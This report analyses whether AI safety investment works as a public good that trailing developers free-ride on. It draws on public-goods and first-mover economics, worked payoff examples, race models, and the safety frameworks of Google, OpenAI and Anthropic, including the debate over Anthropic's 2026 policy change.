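# Do first-mover advantages in AI make safety investment a public good that laggards can free-ride on?

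## Background: public goods, spillovers and early leads

Every company that develops advanced AI has to decide how long to spend making a new system safe before releasing it. A company that is ahead risks its lead by taking that time, because its competitors keep working and may catch up. Safety research also tends to be published, so those competitors can use it. The leading developer could therefore pay for most of the safety work and lose some of its lead, while the developers behind it pay little and share the benefit. Judging whether this weakens the incentive to slow down requires some older ideas from economics, chiefly the public good and the first-mover advantage.

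In this report, the leader is the developer with the most capable systems at a given time, and a laggard is any developer behind it. As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are in front. The strongest Chinese developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind.

### Public goods and free-riding

A public good is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and from which others cannot easily be excluded. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, Bob pays for a streetlight outside his house. He cannot stop his neighbour Sally from walking home by its light, and her doing so leaves him with as much light as before. Some goods have only one of these two properties. It is hard to keep people from fishing in the open sea, but every catch leaves fewer fish for others. A cinema can turn people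 away, but one more viewer takes nothing from the rest of the audience. Economists call this second kind of good a club good.

Free-riding means benefiting from what others pay for without paying a share. Suppose a radio station costs 150 to set up and is worth 100 to Bob and 100 to Sally. If they split the cost, each gains 25. If Bob pays for all of it, Bob loses 50 and Sally gains 100. Bob therefore does better by not contributing, whatever Sally does. If Sally contributes, Bob gains 100 instead of 25, and if Sally does not, Bob gets 0 instead of losing 50. The same is true for Sally, so neither pays and the station is not built, even though both would have gained by splitting the cost.

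The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* ties the incentive to free-ride to three conditions: what each member receives depends mainly on the others' contributions, a member's own contribution costs more than it returns to that member, and one member's choice has little effect on what the rest do. These conditions all hold for millions of taxpayers but may well not for a handful of AI companies that watch each other closely. The entry allows that in a small group, with something important at stake, contributing can be the self-interested choice. It also distinguishes free-riding from the free-rider problem, which is at its worst when nobody contributes and so there is nobody to free-ride on. An absence of visible free-riders among AI developers would therefore be little evidence that they have avoided the problem.

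A spillover is the part of a developer's research that rivals can learn and use without paying for it. Spillovers can be partial, as when a company publishes a general method but withholds the details that make it work well.

### Early leads and shared danger

A first-mover advantage is a lasting gain from arriving first, beyond what a better product would earn. For example, people may stay with an old messaging service because their friends use it, even after somebody builds a nicer one. Marvin Lieberman's encyclopedia entry *First Mover Advantage* (2010) names four market features that can sustain such a gain. The pioneer may have technology it can keep to itself, or may secure scarce resources early. Customers may find it difficult or expensive to switch, or may want the product that other customers already have. Lieberman thinks a first-mover strategy will fail without at least one of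 these features.

Moving first is a less reliable advantage than business schools once taught. The UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* recounts a 1993 study by Golder and Tellis, who found that nearly half of market pioneers failed. These failures then dropped out of researchers' samples, which made pioneering look safer than it was. A 2016 study of European mobile telephony found that the pioneers of second-generation networks lost their advantage in both market share and profit when the third generation arrived. Lieberman's general explanation is that fast technical progress gives rivals more chances to leapfrog the leader. AI is progressing very fast too, but it could differ from other fields if a lead compounds, meaning that being ahead speeds up further progress. This would happen if the best models did much of the work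 of designing their successors.

An early paper in this literature, *First Movers Advantages* (Montgomery and Lieberman, 1988), lists followers' ability to free-ride on the pioneer's investments among the main disadvantages of going first. This complicates the argument about AI safety, which assumes both that the leader has a lasting advantage to lose and that rivals can free-ride on its safety research. If rivals can easily learn whatever the leader knows, its advantage was never going to last, and a few months of delay forfeit less than they seem to. The worry holds at full strength only if rivals can easily adopt the leader's safety research but cannot easily copy what keeps it ahead.

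The remaining idea is a shared hazard, a risk of catastrophe that harms every developer, whichever one causes it. Neighbours in a row of wooden houses face one, since a fire in any kitchen can burn down the whole row. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds an economic model in which a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what every laboratory stood to gain. Each laboratory then bears only part of the danger that its own speed adds. With three similar laboratories, each takes account of about a third of it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, similarly assume that a disaster permanently ends the profits of two competing firms. Both papers count only the developers' own losses, so harm to everyone else would be additional. The prize is what a developer gains by winning the race at its rivals' expense. Because the hazard falls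 on every developer while the prize goes mainly to whoever arrives first, a developer might hurry even while it fears the outcome.

### Three meanings of "safety investment"

Investing in safety can mean producing safety knowledge, applying such knowledge to a company's own systems (safety practice), or accepting delay. These differ in who bears the burden and in what a rival can gain from them.

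| | Who pays | Who benefits | Can a rival copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety knowledge | The developer that does the research | Anyone who learns of it and is able to use it | Yes, once it is out |
| Safety practice | Each developer, for its own systems | That developer and its customers; under a shared hazard, everyone | Only the recipe; the rival must do the work itself |
| Delay | The developer that waits | Under a shared hazard, everyone; rivals also gain time | There is nothing to copy; a rival can only wait as well |

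Safety knowledge consists of methods and findings, such as a test that detects when a model is deceiving its users. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the relevant distinction with the steam engine. The idea of a steam engine is a public good, but any particular engine belongs to somebody and can serve only a limited number of people at once.

Safety practice means applying safety knowledge to a company's own models. Running the deception test on every new model, and retraining the ones that fail, takes staff and computing power that the company could have used for something else. A rival that has read about the test still has to pay to run it. It also needs absorptive capacity, the skill and resources an organisation needs to use knowledge produced elsewhere. Customers prefer products that do not fail them, so a company gets some of the return on safety practice and has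 a commercial reason to pay for it, but it does not capture the value of the protection this work gives everyone else.

Delay is training or releasing a system later than one could, in order to make it safer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes contributions that require giving up resources from those that require restraint, as when factories limit their pollution. Delay is a form of restraint, which makes it different in kind from the other two. A rival can benefit from a delay even if none of the leader's research leaks. If the hazard is shared, each month the leader waits makes the rival a little safer and gives it another month to catch up.

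Waiting reduces danger only if the developer uses the time to learn enough about safety to outweigh the longer exposure to dangerous systems. In Gan's model, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge that keeps protecting later and stronger systems. With the paper's illustrative numbers, a year of safety research at the ordinary rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been. A slower developer reaches each level knowing more, but it also spends more months there, running a system that is already dangerous. The same reasoning underlies pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for pacing in September 2026, and Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced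 support.

### When safety knowledge is public

Any number of people can use a discovery, but the discoverer may be able to keep it secret. While safety knowledge stays secret, it is a club good that only the discoverer can use. It becomes a public good only when the discoverer publishes it or it leaks.

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) give the fullest treatment of the question in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. They expect that intellectual property may hold back an advance in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) for a while, but that such advances will eventually influence the whole field, where open publication has been the custom. They distinguish this knowledge from the computing power, money and specialists that produce it, which a company can keep for itself and can use up. Because a company pays the full cost of producing the knowledge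 but captures only part of the benefit, markets may supply too little safety. They argue this largely by analogy with climate and public health, and do not measure how far AI developers underinvest. They also concede that telling companies to share their safety work, as the public-good label encourages, could discourage them from paying for any.

The simplest version of the free-riding argument overlooks secrecy. A leader that doesn't want to be copied can do safety research without sharing it, so fear of spillovers is more a reason to hide the work than to skip it. But when an unsafe system endangers everyone, hiding the work leaves rivals' systems more dangerous than they need to be, so a leader that takes the hazard seriously may want to be copied.

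The analysis is more complicated when a safety method also makes systems more capable. Blomquist and colleagues think that monitoring tools, testing protocols and shutdown mechanisms can be separated fairly cleanly from capability research. They doubt that this is true of much technical alignment research (work on getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend) or of improvements in reliability. A company that publishes work that improves both safety and capability helps its competitors make their systems safer, but also gives up some of its lead.

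### How separate efforts add up

How tempting it is to free-ride also depends on how individual contributions combine. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates three cases with a city under attack. If the defence depends on the overall strength of one wall, every builder's work adds to it. If the enemy comes over at the lowest point, only the lowest stretch counts. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, the defence depends on the best builder's effort and the others' work adds nothing.

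In Varian's model each party *i* chooses an effort *xᵢ*, at a cost of *cᵢ* per unit, and receives a value *vᵢ* if the system holds. With two parties, the payoff to each is

P(F(x₁, x₂)) · vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

where P is the probability that the system holds and F is the sum, the maximum or the minimum of the two efforts. Take the sum. Each party wants effort to continue until one more unit would cost it more than the added safety is worth to it. The party with the higher ratio of value to cost wants the larger total, and ends up supplying all of it. The other finds that there is already more safety than it would have paid for, and contributes nothing. The same thing happens with the maximum. With the minimum it does not, because effort beyond the other party's level is wasted and effort below it drags down one's own protection. Each party then matches the other, up to the level that the less motivated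 of the two is willing to pay for.

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, concluded that groups fall furthest short of the public good they need when the best single effort determines how much is provided, and come much closer when the weakest does. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this prediction and found strong support for it.

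Safety knowledge resembles the best-effort case, because once one laboratory has found a reliable way to verify a model's behaviour, a second discovery of the same method adds little. Findings from many laboratories also accumulate, so the fit is imperfect, but it is close enough for the theory to predict a lot of free-riding. *Friendly AI as a global public good* (Wulfsohn, 2016) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same resemblance. Writing about governments, Wulfsohn compared the technical problems of AI safety with defence against asteroids, which one country might well pay for alone because its own survival is at stake, and expected a substantial attempt at solving them if there were no race. The two views are compatible, because somebody will probably pay, but a lone payer stops when further research is no longer worth the cost to itself (*vP′ = c*). Three equal developers acting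 together would continue until it was no longer worth the cost to all three (*3vP′ = c*).

Safety practice looks more like a city wall, which protects only as well as its lowest stretch. Under a shared hazard, one careless developer can undo the care of the others if its systems are powerful enough to do the damage. AI developers also compete with one another, unlike the builders of a wall, so one that skimps on safety practice takes on more risk but may get ahead. This weakens Hirshleifer's argument that nobody gains by shirking when shirking lowers one's own protection. Varian's payoffs don't include a prize for getting ahead, but even without one, the developer that finds safety most expensive sets the level for everyone, and a larger field is more likely to include a very reluctant developer.

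In Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm model, the danger depends on how far the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety, so a pause by the lagging firm does not reduce it. A pause by the leader does, but only until the other firm overtakes it.

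## The case that leaders pay for safety and laggards share the benefit

The free-riding argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A lead in AI compounds, so a developer that loses ground now will struggle to win it back.
2. Safety work takes time that the leader could have used to stay ahead.
3. The results of that work reach rivals, who can use them.
4. Rivals do not repay the leader for what the work cost.
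5. The leader therefore does less safety work, and slows down less, than would suit all the developers together.

Premises 1 and 2 are about what the leader gives up, and premises 3 and 4 are about what it fails to get back. The conclusion's standard is the developers' joint interest, which leaves out harm to everyone else.

The conclusion could be false even if all four premises are true, because it depends on how much of its lead the leader loses by doing the safety work and how much the work protects it. If a three-month delay reduces the lead very little, or if the work protects the leader well enough, the leader will do it for its own benefit, even though rivals benefit too.

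### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leader and a laggard are competing for a prize worth 100, and that a catastrophe caused by either would destroy the gains of both. If both go at full speed, the leader has a 70 percent chance of winning, and the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent. Each developer's expected payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, times its chance of winning, times the prize. That is 0.80 × 0.70 × 100 = 56 for the leader and 0.80 × 0.30 × 100 = 24 for the laggard.

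Now suppose the leader spends three months on safety. The laggard uses the time to catch up, so the leader's chance of winning falls to 60 percent. The laggard also adopts the results, and the risk of catastrophe falls to 12 percent. The leader's expected payoff is now 0.88 × 60 = 52.8, and the laggard's is 0.88 × 40 = 35.2. Their combined payoff rises from 80 to 88, but the leader's falls by 3.2, so a leader that cares only about its own payoff will not do the safety work.

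The lower risk is worth 8 in total, and 5.6 of that goes to the leader, who was the likelier winner. If nothing else had changed, the leader would gladly have done the work. But the three-month delay also moves ten percentage points of winning probability from the leader to the laggard, and at the lower level of risk those are worth 8.8. The laggard therefore gains 11.2 in this example, with 8.8 coming from the leader's lost time and only 2.4 from the reduced danger. Formal models of AI races also put the emphasis on lost time.

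The leader will do the work only if its chance of winning stays above 63.6 percent (56 divided by 0.88), which allows a drop of about six points. If the three months lowered its chance by five points, it could expect 0.88 × 65 = 57.2, and it would go ahead even though the laggard would still benefit without contributing. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the first premise. If a lead compounds, a three-month delay could lower the leader's chance by far more than ten points, but if it doesn't, a short delay may lower it by only a point or two, and the conclusion fails.

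The argument also depends on its fourth premise, that the leader and the laggard don't make a deal. The laggard gains 11.2 from the leader's work and the leader loses 3.2, so both would come out ahead if the laggard paid the leader 5 to do it. But the laggard would have to trust the leader to spend the three months on safety, and the leader would have to trust a competitor to pay.

### How spillover changes the leader's choice

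In the example so far, the laggard learns what the leader found. This spillover brings the leader closer to doing the safety work, so it doesn't explain the leader's refusal. Suppose the hazard is still shared but the laggard learns nothing. The leader's work makes its own systems safer but leaves the laggard's as dangerous as before, so the overall risk falls only to 16 percent. The leader can then expect 0.84 × 60 = 50.4, less than the 52.8 it would get if the laggard copied the work. Its chance of winning would have to stay above 66.7 percent for the work to be worthwhile.

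The laggard may not adopt the results, because safety practice would slow it down too. Once the leader has done the research, the laggard can expect 0.84 × 40 = 33.6 if it ignores the results. Adopting them is worthwhile only if its chance of winning stays above 38.2 percent, so it will give up less than two percentage points. Even if it gave up that much, the leader's chance of winning would recover only to 61.8 percent and its payoff to 54.4, still short of 56, so the leader can't rely on the laggard's delay to make up for its own.

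Now suppose that a failure hurts only the developer whose system failed, and that customers prefer the safer product. The leader's safety work cuts its own risk from 20 to 12 percent. If it keeps the work private, it alone can offer the safer product, which wins back some of the customers it lost by being late. Its chance of winning is then 66 percent, and it can expect 0.88 × 66 = 58.1. It does the work because this is better than the 56 it can expect otherwise. If the laggard can copy the work, customers have no reason to prefer the leader, whose chance of winning drops back to 60 percent. The leader can then expect only 52.8, so if it foresees the copying, it will not start. The spillover removes its reason to invest, as in the free-riding argument.

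| Case | Risk | Leader's chance of winning | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety work | 20% | 70% | 56 | 24 | 80 |
| Shared hazard, laggard adopts the work | 12% | 60% | 52.8 | 35.2 | 88 |
| Shared hazard, laggard learns nothing | 16% | 60% | 50.4 | 33.6 | 84 |
| Separate risks, leader keeps the work private | 12% leader, 20% laggard | 66% | 58.1 | 27.2 | 85.3 |
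| Separate risks, laggard copies the work | 12% each | 60% | 52.8 | 35.2 | 88 |

With separate risks, the developers as a group would do best if the leader did the safety work and shared it (88), but they are more likely to get work the leader keeps private (85.3), because that is what the leader is willing to fund. Patents involve the same compromise, in which fewer people can use an invention for a while so that somebody has a reason to invent it.

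The effect of spillover therefore depends on who bears the harm, and real safety work addresses both private and shared harms. A method that stops a coding assistant from deleting its users' files mainly protects the developer's own customers and reputation, so a leader would rather keep it private. But a leader should want its rivals to have a method that stops a very powerful system from escaping human control, because that protects everybody. This is a problem for the free-riding argument, which people usually raise about catastrophic risks, because in the example spillover discourages ordinary reliability work, while the obstacle to work on catastrophic risks is the lost time.

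However, the example assumes that only the leader can do the research. If the laggard could do it too, each might wait for the other, as in Varian's model of the city wall, where the less motivated builder contributes nothing. Spillover would then weaken the incentive to invest even under a shared hazard. The size of this effect would depend on how far behind the laggards are and whether they can do safety research of the same quality.

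### Safety as a collective action problem

A collective action problem arises when everyone in a group would be better off if all of them cooperated, but each has a reason not to. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, applied this idea to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They argued that responsible development "can be seen as a collective action problem" because many companies would prefer to build safer systems than competition allows.

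They start with the reasons companies in any industry have to make safe products: customers avoid dangerous ones, injured people sue, and governments regulate. They think each of these may be too weak for AI. Customers can't easily tell how safe a complex model is, just as airline passengers can't inspect the software that helps fly the plane. Some harm also falls on people who never bought the product. Their example is a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault, which could have hurt pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the car. A company that doesn't pay for harm to bystanders will spend too little on preventing it, even if it has no competitors.

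In the worked example, the leader gains six extra points of winning probability by keeping its safety work private only if customers can tell which system is safer. If they can't, the leader can expect 52.8 whether or not the laggard copies, and it does not invest in either case. The customers' ignorance then deters the investment, and secrecy would not help.

Competition makes the problem worse by raising the value of speed. Askell and colleagues say responsible development includes testing a system and being willing to delay or abandon it, and they expect this to take more time and money than careless development. Developers lose the most by slowing down when being first is especially valuable. This argument uses the second premise and a weaker form of the first, since it requires a first-mover advantage of at least moderate size but not a lead that compounds. Askell and colleagues think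 their analysis also applies to a race with no finish line, where companies keep trying to stay ahead.

"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" lists five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. Companies need to trust each other, to gain a lot if they all cooperate, and to lose a lot if none does. It also helps if a company loses little by cooperating when others don't, and if the others gain little by taking advantage of it. In the worked example, the leader gets 56 at full speed and 50.4 if it does safety work and the laggard doesn't, so it stands to lose 5.6. Reducing that loss makes it easier for the leader to do safety work first.

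Askell and colleagues treat free-riding as a reason for companies not to hurry. Like Montgomery and Lieberman, they count it among the advantages of arriving late. If those advantages outweigh the benefits of being first, companies gain less from speed and are less likely to cut corners on safety. Askell and colleagues accept that this might be true of AI, but describe their paper as an analysis of more pessimistic scenarios. They reach much the same conclusion as the free-riding argument, but base it on competition and harm to bystanders, without assuming that rivals use a leader's safety research.

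For most of the paper, they also assume that companies care only about profit. They don't believe this but use it as a worst case, and they warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven could encourage them to act that way.

More recent disclosures about safety practices and delays support the second premise, that safety work is costly. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused two weeks of training and was keeping its largest planned training run of that kind on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 percent. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported in November that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment,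 security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a policy on severe risks from their models, and each policy has made some safety measures depend on what other developers do.

In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google wrote that "The safety of frontier AI systems is a global public good." It added that some protective measures lose much of their social value unless they cover every system with dangerous capabilities. For example, Google recommended exceptionally strong security against theft for models that could fully automate AI research, but said that the whole field would have to adopt it. Google also warned that its own adoption of the framework "may depend on" whether organizations across the field "adopt similar protocols".

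Google dropped the warning from version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026). It kept the sentence about a global public good, extended it to security, and now says only that some measures work best when the whole industry adopts them. Google still considers rivals when deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. In judging the remaining risk of misuse, it can take into account the capabilities and safeguards of other public models, reasoning that if similar models have few safeguards, releasing one more probably adds little risk. It can also accept its security as adequate if it matches what other developers apply to comparable models. For models that could speed up AI research, only the security comparison applies. These comparisons are narrower than the earlier reservation, which covered the whole framework, but they can still lower the standard that a particular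 model has to meet.

Google's reasoning is different from the free-riding argument, even though it uses the same term. If rivals were free-riding on Google's security, they would be safer because of it. Google worries that nobody would be much safer, because thieves could steal a similar model from a company with weaker security. Protection then depends on the least secure company. A company in this position holds back because its effort would be wasted, even if its rivals would learn nothing from it.

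OpenAI's clause is the most detailed about when the company may relax its standards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allowed the company to require weaker safeguards if another developer released a highly dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI said the last requirement was meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety." Critics still singled out the clause, Fortune (2025) reported when it appeared. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but it was still using the existing one on September 1, when its *Path to Astra* classed a new model at the critical level for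 cybersecurity.

Anthropic has changed its position the most. Williams and Freund describe the change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in September 2023, set out capability levels and the protections each required. Anthropic committed to pausing development if it could not put the protections in place before reaching the next level. In February 2026 it dropped this commitment and separated the measures it would take regardless of what others did from those it only recommended to the whole industry. Protection against theft by government hackers, for example, became a recommendation.

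The February text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the reason for the change. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet. In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons: tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger level, governments had acted slowly, and some of the higher protections might be impossible for one company to achieve. It also said that it had put its existing protections in place alone and at reasonable cost, so by its own account the worry was about more demanding measures to come.

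In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts the third premise but treats it as a reason to do safety work. Anthropic's original plan, which Amodei calls a race to the top, included the hope that other companies would adopt published safety methods. In this reasoning, Anthropic fears falling behind because of the first two premises, and it does not complain that rivals use its safety research for free.

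### When Anthropic would still delay

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. In it, the company promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. The term covers models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost, or that come with a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, probably because AI is automating the research.

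In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It promises to delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise ends if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead. In the second situation, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of the same kind. It promises to delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

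One of the two promises depends on being ahead and the other on rivals being careful, so neither applies in a close race with at least one careless rival. In the worked example, the leader also has the least reason to wait in such a race, because a short delay greatly lowers its chance of winning and the rival will not adopt the results. A leader far in front can delay and still keep its chance of winning above the threshold, which is roughly the situation Anthropic's first promise covers.

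Anthropic also clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, and under its current policy it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. This states an intention but does not oblige the company to act. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the ground that its models add little to the danger already created by others, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report that makes the case.

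The three companies' clauses give the least careful developer a lot of influence. If one company released a powerful model with poor safeguards, Google's next model could look less risky by comparison, and OpenAI could have grounds to relax its requirements. Anthropic would no longer be bound by its promise to match its competitors, which applies only if all of them are careful. OpenAI would still have to keep its safeguards above the other developer's level, which limits how far standards could slide, but that level could be very low.

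These documents are better evidence of what the companies will do than of why they will do it, because a company that wants to move fast for commercial reasons has a strong motive to say that its rivals leave it no choice.

### The dispute over Anthropic's change

Critics of the February 2026 policy disagreed about whether the old pause commitment was a good idea, but many thought Anthropic had broken its word. Zvi Mowshowitz's April blog post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that people had relied on the commitment and that abandoning it would make it harder for laboratories and governments to trust one another. Oliver Habryka, whom Mowshowitz quotes, reported that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but said the company should still answer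 for having made the promise. Ruben Bloom saw a pattern in Anthropic's assurances. Staff had told him in 2022 that the company would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities, and when it did, they pointed to the scaling policy as the reason not to worry.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that, in his personal view, the commitment had never been absolute. Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. He conceded that people could easily have thought the promise was binding. Under an escape clause in the previous version, Anthropic might lower its own protections if another developer passed a danger level without equivalent ones and posed a serious risk to the world, since the additional risk from Anthropic's models would be small.

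Mowshowitz thought this clause was much narrower than what replaced it. It covered an emergency created by somebody else, whereas Anthropic now seemed willing to reach the danger levels first unless others had agreed to hold back. That fairly describes a close race, but it leaves out Anthropic's promise to delay when it is clearly ahead. The promise may not apply often, because it requires clear evidence that no competitor is close, which would be hard to get while several companies are near the front and keep their best models private.

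Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the company had misjudged how much progress there would be on policy and coordination by 2026, and was trying to find the commitments that would do the most good in a less promising environment. He thought the new commitments still had some force, particularly the promise to publish regular risk reports and involve outside reviewers. Habryka answered that a commitment isn't firm if the company is still experimenting with which commitments to make.

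Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, were at first critical of Anthropic's policy change but became more favourable. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause under the old policy, and thought the policy discouraged it from admitting that a model had crossed a danger level, because doing so would trigger expensive measures. They preferred an honest statement of what the company would do. But they also thought a real pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have helped solve the collective action problem that it gave as its reason for not pausing. They worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also argued that if the problem really was one of collective action, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation.

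Anthropic has since moved in that direction. In November 2026, Amodei outlined legislation that would include speed limits on AI development. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly called for collective action among the leading laboratories, combined with government measures that change their incentives.

Anthropic also slowed down voluntarily. On November 30 it announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit error if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant sacrifice. Six weeks probably does not qualify, but it is more than a strict reading of the free-riding argument would predict for a leader with close rivals and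 no obligation to wait.

It is also unclear how much Anthropic gave up. Amodei says that the company has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. But Nolan reported that its shares rose by about 7 percent when the stock market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially as rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in code-breaking had circulated that weekend. Still, investors did not behave as though the company had permanently lost its lead in those six weeks.

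## The case that the prize, not the spillover, keeps developers racing

In the worked example, when the hazard was shared, the leader held back on safety work because it would lose time. Several formal models give a similar explanation of AI races, in which developers hurry because speed helps them win the prize and because each one bears only part of the danger it adds. Neither reason requires rivals to use the leader's safety research, so a leader that kept all its findings secret would still be under pressure to race.

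### Cutting corners to win

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Their model, which became a journal article in 2016, has four steps:

1. Chance gives each of *n* teams a capability *c*, somewhere between 0 and a maximum *μ*.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
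3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*. The team with the highest score builds the AI.
4. The AI works with a probability equal to the winner's *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e* to a team, where *e* is the team's "enmity" towards its rivals. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

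Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by about *ε/μ*. Winning rather than losing is worth *es* to it, where *e* is the enmity between teams, so it gains *εes/μ*. But if it would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n* with *n* teams, the cut adds *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain equals the expected loss when *s = μ/(en)*. With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance that the AI causes a disaster. With four teams, safety falls to 0.25, because a team's own carelessness hurts it only if it wins, and it expects to win less often against more rivals.

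If everyone's capability is public, the outcome depends on *Δ*, the gap in capability between the leader and the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below *s − Δ*, which is roughly its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as *s* is at most *Δ/e*, and the leader chooses that level, or complete safety if the gap is large enough. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader with a gap of 0.3 takes a 70 percent risk of disaster, while a leader with a gap of 1 takes none. Anthropic's promise to delay if it has a significant lead follows similar logic.

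Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. With full enmity and *μ* = 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Teams that know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities all behave like an average team. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to skimp on safety. Having no information is always the safest of the three cases, and public information can be safer than private information when enmity and *μ* are both low.

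More teams usually mean more danger, but they can mean less when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win in a large field. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 6, the risk is about 2 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five.

The pressure in this model comes entirely from enmity, which measures how much better winning is than losing. At *e* = 0 every team chooses complete safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses this feature to study what happens if the winner must give away part of its profits. Suppose the winner gives half to causes that every firm values 60 percent as much as having the money itself. Enmity then effectively falls from 1 to 0.625, and a leader with a gap of 0.3 raises its safety from 0.3 to 0.48, even though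 no team has learned anything from another.

The model's *s* combines what this report earlier called safety practice and delay. Teams in the model can't produce or copy safety knowledge. The model therefore shows that a race to cut corners can occur without spillover, but not whether spillover would make the race better or worse.

### Racing for something with negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the firm down. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more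 likely to be catastrophic.

Their most striking result is that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, the expected value of achieving AGI is negative, yet the firms race anyway. Below that level, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, a catastrophe costs every firm 200, and the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent whoever wins. The winner can expect 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20. A firm that loses the race, or never enters it, can expect −80, because it shares the catastrophe but not the prize. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, an outcome worth 0 to each, but if somebody is going to build it, each would rather be the one. Dziuda said that firms race "because other firms are racing" in an account of the research from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of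 the three economists work.

UChicago Harris also reported that an AI company in this position could sincerely want regulation that slows everybody down while investing billions in going faster. Its public warnings about danger would not contradict its behaviour.

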